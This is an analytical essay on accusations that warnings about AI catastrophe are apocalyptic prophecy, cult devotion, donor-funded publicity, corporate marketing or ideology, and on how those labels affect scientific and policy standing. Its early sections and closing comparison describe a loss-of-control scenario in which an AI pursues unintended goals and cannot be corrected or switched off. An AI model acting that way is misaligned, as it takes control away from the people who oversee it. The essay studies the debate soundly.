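# Charges of apocalypticism and the scientific credibility of warnings about AI catastrophe

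## What does it mean to call a warning apocalyptic?

Some AI researchers, executives and philosophers warn that advanced AI could kill humanity or permanently take control away from it. Their critics often reply in religious terms, calling the warnings prophecies and the people who give them doomers or a cult. One prominent critic is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. While he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he dismissed existential fears about AI as "preposterous" and akin to an "apocalyptic cult", according to TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He also complained about the effect on listeners, writing that pessimists "just get depressed and give up", as quoted in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*. His view had not softened by October 2026, when *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun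 has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he also considered Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded".

These remarks combine a judgement that the claim is false, a comparison to a kind of religious group, and a worry about morale. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the other two.

### The claim and its probability

People who warn of AI catastrophe claim that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. News reports tend to carry the most dramatic version of this claim. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, told Scripps News viewers that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. But people who say AI "could" do this differ widely on how likely it is. Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist who studies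 the AI safety scene around San Francisco, told TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that some people there consider a hostile AI takeover highly probable, while others grant only that it is possible.

One of the two main routes to catastrophe is misuse, where people build or use an AI system to do harm on purpose. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) thinks this is the hardest case for sceptics to answer. He argues that they may find a flaw in any particular story about an accident, but nothing seems able to stop a person who sets out to design a dangerous system. This argument supports the claim that there is some danger, but extinction would also require a system powerful enough to kill everyone and defences that fail.

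The other route is loss of control, which doesn't require anyone to intend harm. An AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and people cannot correct it or switch it off. Many versions of this scenario include an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design increasingly intelligent computers until human oversight falls behind. The researcher Jacob Coxon had something like this in mind when he resigned from Anthropic. In a post that the science writer Philip Ball quotes in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), Coxon accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

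People in this debate often state a p(doom), their own probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10 per cent. Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television. A p(doom) is a degree of belief, not a frequency calculated from past cases, and two people's numbers are comparable only if they describe the same event over the same period. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years. The broad claim also includes mass death short of extinction, permanent loss of control and later dates, so his probability for it must be at least as high. He therefore disagrees with someone who gives the broad claim 5 per cent, but may agree with someone who gives it 30 per cent.

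A "doomer" is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, though few people seem to call themselves that. Kaplan told TechTarget that he had never heard anyone in AI safety do so. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, associated its use mostly with "effective accelerationists", who want to build AI as fast as possible. He called it "basically a group signifier", a word that shows the speaker and the target belong to different camps.

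### Apocalypse with and without God

"Apocalypse" comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, meaning a revelation or disclosure, which is the first word of the last book of the New Testament. In this older sense, a human being receives a hidden truth from a divine source. The Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements (CDAMM) traces how the meaning loosened. In 1894 the journalist John Swinton wrote of "prophecies of approaching apocalypse" in a book about labour, and in 1940 an American magazine used the word for the threat across the Atlantic. When people use the word now, they usually mean an end caused by humans or nature.

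The dictionary's working definition covers both senses. It includes belief in the "impending or possible" destruction of the world, in a physical global catastrophe, or in the radical transformation of society, and it treats revelation as secondary. The claim that AI poses a catastrophic risk fits this definition, as does the belief that a large asteroid may one day hit the Earth, because the definition doesn't depend on the evidence for a belief. The charge against AI warnings usually relies on a narrower definition, the belief that the present order will *soon* end in a final crisis, often followed by a transformed world. A person who gives an AI catastrophe a 2 per cent chance over the next century fits the broad definition but not the narrow one. Coxon, who wrote of a danger to everyone by the end of the decade, comes much closer to the narrow one.

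Millenarianism is the expectation of a transformed world. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in Revelation, but scholars also apply it to Buddhist, Hindu, Muslim and secular movements. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) describes several types that the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger distinguished. Catastrophic millennialists expect the present order to perish before a better one replaces it, and progressive millennialists expect people to build the better order by their own work. In avertive apocalypticism, people can escape the great catastrophe if they respond in the right way. Warnings about AI that come with demands, such as a law or a halt to development, look avertive, because demands would be pointless if the end were fixed. The despair that LeCun describes is a different attitude, but listeners may feel it even when the speaker does not.

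Scholars in this field are wary of their own comparisons. In *Apocalypse without God* (2022), Ben Jones warns against drawing spurious connections and finding influences in texts where there are none. CenSAMM gives a political reason for caution, noting that liberal writers have used millenarian language to discredit rivals on the left and right as "extremist" or "fanatical".

In *Arguing the Apocalypse* (1994), the rhetoric scholar Stephen O'Leary looked for recurring patterns in what apocalyptic speakers say. He assumed that these speakers do persuade people, although belief in a coming end had often been dismissed as plain irrationality. He found that they rely on three topics, which a review in *The Long View* lists as evil, time and authority. The literary scholar Berger, in *Ends and Means*, connects the first two by explaining that the speaker accounts for the evil in the world by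 promising that time, and evil with it, will end. Authority concerns why anyone should believe the speaker.

O'Leary also distinguished a tragic frame, in which events lead inevitably to catastrophe, from a comic one, in which people make mistakes, may learn from them and can start again. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sounds tragic, but it is conditional and leaves open the possibility that nobody builds it.

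O'Leary's main case is the Millerites, Americans of the 1830s and 1840s who followed William Miller's prophecy of Christ's return. Many had campaigned against slavery or drink, and they turned to Miller as they came to see the evils of their society as systemic. Berger thinks that O'Leary's account of their rhetoric does not explain why they wanted the world to end, and that it plays down the economic and political causes. Critics of AI warnings could use "apocalyptic" to mean either a pattern of argument or a desire for the world to end, and evidence of the first is not by itself evidence of the second.

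Apocalyptic reasoning also appears outside religion. In 1990 Iben Browning's prediction of an earthquake at New Madrid, Missouri, caused widespread panic in the American Midwest. O'Leary (1997), in *Apocalyptic Argument and the Anticipation of Catastrophe*, found reasoning typical of religious apocalyptic in the debate over this predicted local disaster. He used the case to dispute the sociologist Daniel Bell's separation of prophecy from prediction. O'Leary argued that the two share form and substance, and that both depend for their effect on hope, fear and excitement about what is coming. If he is right, showing that an AI warning has an apocalyptic form does not settle whether it is a good forecast.

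### Why sociologists came to distrust "cult"

In its oldest sense, "cult" means collective worship. Sociologists of religion adopted the word from Ernst Troeltsch, a German theologian, as a technical term for one type of religious group. *Definitions of Cult* (1993), by James T. Richardson, describes how a strongly negative popular meaning displaced the technical one. A few scholars tried to save the term with definitions that combined the two meanings, but Richardson thought this was futile. He advised scholars to avoid the word and courts to keep it out of legal proceedings, because its meaning had become confused and hostile.

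Rebecca Moore writes in *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?*, on SDSU's Jonestown site, that "cult" is a hostile name for religions "of which we disapprove". People who use the word also tend to call the group's teaching brainwashing and its community a compound. Most scholars now prefer "new religious movement", a term whose use Atla's *A Genealogy of a Subject Heading* traces in reference works and library catalogues.

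In everyday speech, a cult is a closed group with extreme devotion to a leader or a belief. Parts of that definition can be investigated, for example by asking how freely people leave the circles where AI fears are common, or whether members contradict the leading figures in public. Critics who call these circles a cult are judging them before anyone has investigated such questions.

### Drawing the edge of science

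Calling a warning a prophecy also places it outside science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Gieryn (1983) coined the term "boundary work" for rhetoric that attributes selected characteristics to science so that some rival falls outside it. Philosophers had long tried to find the property that separates science from everything else, and Gieryn thought they had made no progress. Yet people draw the line every day, as when a journal editor rejects a manuscript as unscientific or an agency funds physicists but not psychics.

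One of his cases is the quarrel over phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh. Phrenologists held that the brain has a separate organ for each mental faculty, and that the organ's size shows the faculty's strength. They claimed to read character from the bumps on a skull. Until at least 1820, the public regarded George Combe, their leading advocate in the city, as a man of science. The medical school's anatomists and their allies began trying to take that reputation away.

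Critics made three complaints about phrenologists. The first was that religious and political ambitions spoiled their judgement. The second was that their theories were too vague to test. When the philosopher William Hamilton measured the cerebellum and found the opposite of what Combe had predicted about men and women, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. The third was that phrenologists bypassed the experts by appealing to the public. Combe answered that the experts had already made up their minds, and he compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton.

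The anatomists won. The university refused to give Combe its chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Physiological psychologists adopted some ideas from phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, but did not accept Combe as one of their own.

Gieryn saw three interests that boundary work can serve. The anatomists wanted to monopolize professional authority by making their rivals into outsiders. The physicist John Tyndall, in Victorian London, wanted to expand into territory that clergymen and engineers held. He presented science as empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy, and as theoretical and pure when he argued against the engineers. A 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences defended scientists' autonomy. It used a distinction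 between basic research and technology to argue that the government should not restrict scientific communication as a way of keeping know-how from the Soviet Union.

Gieryn did not accuse any of them of bad faith. Tyndall could describe science in both ways because both descriptions are accurate. One side's interest in excluding the other also does not show that the excluded side was right. Hamilton's measurements counted against phrenology regardless of what the anatomists stood to gain.

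All three Edinburgh complaints have counterparts in the dispute over AI, where critics have called the warnings "crypto-religious" and "pseudoscientific", two of several dozen epithets that Yampolskiy collected. But people who give the warnings draw boundaries too. Yampolskiy calls the most dismissive critics "AI risk deniers", likens them to people who deny climate change, and argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts because they do not study safety. He appeals to a scientific consensus of the AI safety community, but people mostly join that community because they already take the risk seriously, so the consensus is weaker evidence than it sounds. He concedes that doubt about *future* superintelligent systems deserves the milder name of scepticism, because nobody can yet test them. Other writers draw the line within the field, as Pinker (2026) does in *Will We All Go Together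 When We Go?* by separating "AI safety" from "AI doom".

### Three uses of a label

A label such as "apocalyptic" can describe a style, explain a belief or disqualify a speaker, and different evidence bears on each.

The word "apocalyptic" can describe a warning's style, and it is accurate if the warning has the features of apocalyptic prophecy. In *Culture and the Credibility of Catastrophe*, the anthropologist Rayner lists some features of prophecies of doom: a force greater than human beings, and a strong moral demand, either to reform so that disaster passes or to set up a better order after it. He also finds these features in modern warnings that claim a scientific basis. A reader can check this description against the text, and it may be accurate for a warning that is true. A sound flood warning, for example, also involves an overwhelming force and a demand that people change what they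 are doing.

Calling a warning apocalyptic can be a way of explaining why people believe it. *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024), on Oxford's Uehiro blog, argues that the appeal of apocalyptic stories should probably make us discount predictions of disaster to some degree. This explanation is a psychological hypothesis, and it needs evidence that people are persuaded by the appeal of the story rather than by the arguments. James Hughes, in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, argues that millennial habits of mind can lead people to underestimate catastrophic risks as well as to exaggerate them.

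To disqualify a speaker is to tell the audience that it need not listen. How much that matters depends on what the audience was relying on. If a speaker sets out an argument step by step, listeners can examine the steps without considering who the speaker is. A p(doom) given without an argument is supported only by the speaker's judgement, so it is fair to ask about the speaker's track record, motives and associates. Ball similarly complains that journalists covering Coxon and Hubinger assumed that people who build the technology must know best, and asked little about where the claims came from. Calling a group a "cult" is a poor way to raise such questions, because it discredits everybody in the group, including those who have given their reasons.

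### Standing and truth

A claim has scientific standing to the degree that researchers treat it as legitimate to study, test and cite, and policy standing to the degree that governments treat it as a reason to fund, monitor or regulate. Labels such as "apocalyptic" can affect both kinds of standing, but not whether the claim is true. A claim can be true without having either kind of standing, and it can have one kind without having the other or being true.

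Combe lost his scientific standing but kept some influence on policy. He successfully lobbied for rehabilitation programmes in prisons, arguing that prisoners should train for work that suited their innate capacities, which phrenologists would identify by feeling their heads. Tyndall kept his scientific standing, but when he pressed for more fundamental research into lighthouse illumination as scientific adviser to Britain's Board of Trade, the Board followed its engineers instead.

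A true idea can also lack scientific standing for a long time. In the 1980s LeCun proposed that artificial neural networks could imitate the human brain, and TIME reports that many people mocked his ideas as fantastical for decades. Those ideas now underlie generative AI. But ridiculed ideas can also be false, as Combe's were when he made the same comparison with Galileo. Ideas with scientific standing often turn out to be false too, since researchers routinely test respectable hypotheses and many of them fail.

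Scientific standing also comes in degrees, and a warning can have some of it even when experts doubt the warning. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reviewed the arguments for an intelligence explosion and for a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Yampolskiy quotes the panel as expressing "overall skepticism" about both, but it had still treated them as claims for computer scientists to examine.

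## Who calls AI risk a cult or a doomsday prophecy, and what do they allege?

People who describe AI warnings in religious terms include technology investors, a White House adviser, left-wing journalists and scholars of AI ethics. Some think the people giving the warnings have lost their judgement. Others suspect that a few rich donors are paying for a campaign, or that AI companies talk about extinction to sell their products and distract from other issues. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the ideology behind the warnings, and the investor Peter Thiel has linked the warnings to the Antichrist.

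Much of this criticism targets effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported accusations of "cult-like behavior" and alarmism.

### Irrational devotion

LeCun wrote of "apocalyptic cults" after someone shared on X messages from an online group of PauseAI, which campaigns to stop AI development. One member had trouble sleeping and eating, and another described six months of panic. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, responded to the same messages. According to The Decoder, he had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they were sure AI would kill them within 10 or 20 years, and from others who saw no need to save because they thought AI would soon make everyone rich. He called both camps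 "eschatological cults", meaning cults concerned with the end of the world.

Chollet at least applied the comparison to both optimists and pessimists. But his evidence was a few anecdotes, and the person who shared the messages said the warnings did not affect everyone in the group the same way. Giving up on a pension is also a poor test of irrationality, since someone with good reason to expect to die within ten years would do the same.

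On 6 June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told people to stop "freaking out" about AI, as Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. His essay, on the website of his firm a16z, contains the most detailed version of the cult charge. He wrote that the AI risk movement had "all the hallmarks of a millenarian apocalypse cult", then copied Wikipedia's description of millenarianism and inserted phrases about AI in brackets. He matched the coming transformation of society with the arrival of AI, the dramatic events that believers think necessary with AI bans and airstrikes on data centres, and the purified world that follows with "AI bans" again.

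The description fits only loosely, because a ban on AI would keep the world much as it is, which is unlike most ideas of paradise. The part that fits best, a belief in a coming change after which nothing will be the same, also fits Andreessen. He opens his essay with the "good news" that AI may save the world, and he calls the spread of AI "a moral obligation".

He also gave two arguments that do not depend on calling anyone a cultist. The first was that AI is code without goals of its own and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This bears on loss of control but not on misuse, where a person supplies the goal. Even for loss of control, a system would not have to be alive to pursue an objective its makers did not intend. His second argument was that the people giving the warnings offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that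 danger was near. It is fair to ask them for this, and the Edinburgh anatomists made a similar complaint about phrenology. Those giving the warnings could respond by naming observations that would raise or lower their p(doom).

Andreessen discussed motives only after making these arguments, and said he would not normally do so. He attributed the warnings to vanity and money as well as cult devotion. He said some AI developers exaggerate the danger to make their own work look important, some "AI safety experts" are paid to be alarmed, and others belong to the cult.

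Other critics focus more on the record of failed prophecies than on the believers' state of mind. A February 2026 essay from Just Tech presented the doomer scenario alongside a list of dates on which people had expected the apocalypse.

### Hidden donors and coordinated publicity

LeCun said that a small number of radicals had gained influence over policymakers with money from "wealthy-yet-terrified donors". In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and she traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin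 Moskovitz, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

The money is real, and Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation and by far the largest funder on the map, defended its grants as "thoughtful nonpartisan work". Sacks had much less evidence that the money had changed what Americans think. He cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. But the two countries also differ in their media, politics and economies, so the gap cannot show what effect the donors had. Stronger evidence would be a rise in distrust after the money arrived, with the largest rise among people who had seen the campaigns.

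Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg a reason for doubt. He said that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, not the fears the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the public's main fears are not the ones the donors paid to promote.

The charge came back in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made headlines. The researcher Parker Thayer called it the start of "a VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" for Democrats who wanted to regulate AI. According to *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026), Thayer's evidence was that accounts belonging to known doomers had amplified Coxon's post in its first minutes, which count most in the platform's algorithm. He also said that they shared funders with the AI companies, and that Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic. Elon Musk, who owns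 a competing AI company, replied that someone had long been preparing the ground for "this psy op (for lack of a better term)".

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) concluded that Coxon had been a doomer before he trained a large AI model, and that his resignation was part of an orchestrated strategy. Goertzel pointed to Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received effective altruist grants. A year later Coxon reportedly won a $20,159 scholarship from a foundation of Moskovitz's, though Goertzel called the exact figure "online gossip". Goertzel still thought Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt".

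Goertzel's chronology matters only because many listeners took Coxon to be a programmer who became frightened by what he saw at work. If he was frightened before he got there, his resignation is weaker evidence of what goes on inside the companies, though he could still be right. Quick reposts don't prove a plan, because people who share a fear will spread a post about it with or without instructions. An agreed publicity schedule would be better evidence, but such planning is ordinary among people who want a law passed. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) nonetheless treated what he called "a premeditated effort" to win support for an AI slowdown as something to expose in *The Stanford Review*.

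### A sales pitch or a decoy

Other critics suspect the companies more than the activists. The simplest version of their charge is that executives call AI dangerous to make their products sound powerful. LeCun makes both this charge and the cult charge. He told Axios in 2026, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they gain when their products seem powerful, Capacity reported.

A second version involves regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. Andreessen explained it with an old example from economics, the US ban on alcohol in the 1920s, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from by selling illegal drink. He thinks that some people who call for AI regulation are as sincere as the Baptists were, but that large companies will use them as cover to obtain rules that keep out competitors. His precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which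 was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" and, in his view, left them larger. He admits that this could happen even if the sincere advocates are right.

In the third version, talk of extinction serves to distract from harms AI already causes. Writing for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argued that AI executives answer evidence of harm by pointing to a much greater future harm, much as tobacco executives answered it by calling for more research. He noted that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, was repeating the words of an open letter that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic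 had signed. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

This sequence is consistent with a diversion, but the release of ChatGPT could also explain it. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, between the earlier documents and von der Leyen's speech, and changed many people's ideas of what AI could do. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

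Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is "a highly convenient way" to avoid addressing known harms. She found the timing suspicious, because the warnings of September 2026 came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. In Ball's account, the industry drew on old stories about intelligent machines and promoted an image of technologists as geniuses beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe the myth themselves.

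Academic critics had made related complaints in 2023. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged readers "to recognise when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on present problems. This is boundary work, since it treats one set of AI risks as science and the other as science fiction. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* described how academic ethicists similarly criticised technology leaders who emphasise calamity.

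In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," it concluded. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that people can worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Their example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Price and Connelly suggested a crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone, which was the rate in commercial aviation of about one serious accident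 in 10 million flights.

Their second argument is stronger. The first is true of an individual's worries, but governments have limited money and attention, so the editors could still be right that one risk was crowding out the other. The second doesn't estimate the danger, but it shows that *Nature* needed a strong case before dismissing it, and Price and Connelly saw no sign that the editors had assembled the expertise to make one. They also acknowledged an important difference from *Challenger*, whose engineers had designed the part they were worried about. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of an AI system that does not exist yet.

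### A harmful ideology

Gebru and Torres make a different accusation. They think a group of overlapping ideologies, which they named TESCREAL, drives the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from Gebru's research institute, lists the ideologies behind the acronym as transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope to transform humanity through technology, expect machines to surpass humans, or want to spread intelligence through space. "Rationalist" refers to the community around Yudkowsky and the online forum LessWrong, where many of the arguments about AI catastrophe developed. Longtermists give great weight to the distant future, so many of them put preventing extinction ahead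 of more immediate causes.

Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, that movement's racism and ableism persist among people building AGI, who use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. Silva and Oduro (2026) explain in *Whose Safety?* that people who believe a technology could create paradise also have reason to fear it, because anything that powerful could destroy humanity. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, therefore treats the boosters and the doomers as branches of one family.

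This explains why people who fear superintelligence so often go to work on building it, which the cult charge leaves unexplained. But a belief's origins are weak evidence about whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed important parts of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, and statisticians still use their methods because the methods work. Gebru and Torres have a stronger argument when they discuss what the ideology leads people to do, such as building systems that harm marginalised groups or concentrate power. Evidence of those harms would count against the builders whether or not AI could also cause a catastrophe.

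Their advice is to build systems for defined tasks, with safety procedures suited to each, and to stop trying to build a machine that knows everything. Yudkowsky, whom they place inside the TESCREAL movement, also wants nobody to build superintelligence, but Torres remains critical of Yudkowsky's allies. In the September newsletter *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" and described Anthropic as basically an effective altruist organisation.

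### The Antichrist

Most people who call AI warnings apocalyptic mean that the warnings are groundless. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, instead takes the apocalypse seriously and thinks people who warn about AI are helping the Antichrist. In September 2025 he began four private lectures in San Francisco. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025) reported his claim that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

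Thiel's Antichrist gains power by talking constantly about Armageddon, so that frightened people accept peace without looking closely at what they are giving up. Arc quotes Thiel as saying that the Antichrist's slogan is "peace and safety", a phrase from the First Letter to the Thessalonians. Thiel developed the idea in a 2026 essay with Sam Wolfe, which draws on a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov about an Antichrist whom the world admires as a humanitarian. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, explains that in this scheme climate activists and AI safety researchers naively build the treaties and regulators that a future tyrant could take over.

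The political argument here doesn't depend on theology. An authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere could also use its power for other things, and people could reasonably fear that. But this is an objection to the remedy, and it leaves open whether AI is dangerous. Thiel called stagnation and existential risks "complementary, not contradictory", so he could accept that AI is dangerous and still prefer that danger to a world government.

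Lichtenberg objects that the religious framing shuts down debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with agents of the Antichrist. He also notes that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments. That is a reason to check Thiel's argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument, just as Moskovitz's money doesn't refute Coxon.

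### Believers or liars?

These charges rest on conflicting assumptions about sincerity. People who call the doomers a cult assume that they mean what they say, while people who call the warnings a sales pitch assume that the speakers are insincere or at least exaggerating. Both charges can be true of different people, such as a devoted activist and a calculating executive. But they can't both explain the same warning from the same executive unless, as Ball suggests, he came to believe his own advertising.

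| Charge | Do the speakers believe the warning? | What would support the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Irrational devotion | Yes | Members who cannot dissent or who ignore contrary evidence |
| Hidden donors | Possibly | Payments for particular messages, or publicity plans agreed in advance |
| Sales pitch | No, or less than they say | Executives who dismiss the risk in private |
| Decoy | It makes no difference | Attention or regulation that moved away from present harms |
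| Harmful ideology | Usually | Harmful decisions that people made because of the ideology |
| Antichrist | Yes, naively | Safety rules that grow into unchecked global power |

The critics also disagree about what the donors want. Sacks and Thayer say effective altruists are trying to strangle the AI industry. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies to oppose them. Both sides can cite the fact that Moskovitz and Tallinn own part of Anthropic.

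One way to test whether people's warnings are sincere is to look at what they do. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the fast.ai website, argued that executives who had signed a statement about the risk of extinction should shut down their data centres at once if they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. They did not, so they probably did not believe the danger was that close. But executives could sincerely warn of extinction and keep their data centres running if they expected the danger to come from later systems, or thought that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Their decision might still be reckless or mistaken.

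The charges are useful to the people who make them. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that he said he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. Sacks came to the White House from venture capital and favours light regulation. For both men and for Thiel, discrediting the warnings removes a reason to regulate. Kayser-Bril, Lennard, and Gebru and Torres discredit the same warnings for nearly the opposite purpose, because they want the public to hold AI companies responsible for discrimination, pollution or military uses now. Musk's position is harder to place, because Lennard lists him among the executives who called for a slowdown in the same period that he was calling Coxon's publicity a psy op.

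### Alexander's reply to the sales-pitch charge

In October 2026, the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander responded in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* to claims that AI company executives warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract from present harms or capture regulators. He called all three claims "clearly false" and gave three reasons.

His first reason was that experts outside the big companies are just as worried. He cited a survey in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, put at least a 10 per cent chance on extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. He also named people who had left the industry to give warnings. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Meanwhile LeCun, who is not worried, runs an AI company worth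 $3 billion.

This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence about why their executives repeat it, since Andreessen's "bootleggers" profit from the sincerity of the "Baptists". Alexander also says that people at AI companies are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, but a list of prominent people who are worried doesn't show how common worry is in each group. Some of those outsiders also work for organisations whose donors hold shares in Anthropic, although this doesn't apply to most of the academics in the survey.

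Alexander's second reason was that the executives gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei had no job in technology in October 2013, when he took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky about the risk from superintelligence. As an OpenAI employee in 2017, he said in an interview that he hoped rival AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

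Amodei cannot have been advertising Anthropic in 2013, because it did not exist. But a sincere belief can later become useful, and someone who has held it for years may still choose when and how loudly to express it. A critic of regulatory capture would see the coalition that Hedley proposed in 2017 as a cartel in the making. Amodei's long record shows that he did not invent his reasons for wanting cooperation, but it does not show who would benefit from that cooperation.

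The third reason was that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". This argument works best against the advertising theory. Few companies tell customers that their product might kill them, and Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a disaster. Lennard, too, mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings. The argument is weaker against the other theories. A company could accept a few bad days on the stock market in return for rules that kept out competitors for years, and one that wanted to avoid questions about its data centres might not mind the fall. Companies also sometimes adopt foolish strategies, so the foolishness of a plot doesn't rule it out.

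Alexander's reasons refute the idea that executives made up the danger to sell AI, but not Lennard's claim that the talk of extinction was convenient whatever the executives believed. Assessing her claim requires evidence of what happened to attention and policy, which Amodei's opinions in 2013 don't provide.

### "Denier" as a label in the other direction

These accusations predate 2023. The insults in Yampolskiy's 2021 collection fall into much the same groups. "AI Apocalypsarians" and "nerd Apocalypse" are religious. "Paranoid" and "AI anxiety" imply mental disturbance, while "mendacious FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and "opportunism" imply dishonesty. "Deplorable beliefs" is a moral judgement, and "Frankenstein complex" implies that the whole subject is fiction. Yampolskiy collected examples rather than counting a sample, so the list shows the range of the abuse but not how common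 it was.

His own label for the other side, "AI risk denier", dates from 2015, and he later adapted its definition from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. Much like Andreessen, he took a general description of people he considered unreasonable and applied it to his opponents. His label is also boundary work, and it has a weaker basis than "climate change denier" because climate scientists have a long record of measurements behind their consensus.

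Yampolskiy also questions the doubters' motives. He writes that AI researchers and executives have careers and shares that depend on unobstructed development, and that tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Kayser-Bril also invokes the tobacco industry, but against executives who say AI is dangerous. Someone who judged by motives alone would therefore have to distrust the companies whether they called AI dangerous or safe.

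The two sides' arguments can be compared apart from the name-calling. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. One comparison was between LeCun and Yampolskiy, who both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do. LeCun expects progress to be gradual and people to develop countermeasures as they go, including personal AI assistants that would filter out manipulation by other AI systems. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the software would have to remain free of errors forever and a single failure might be final.

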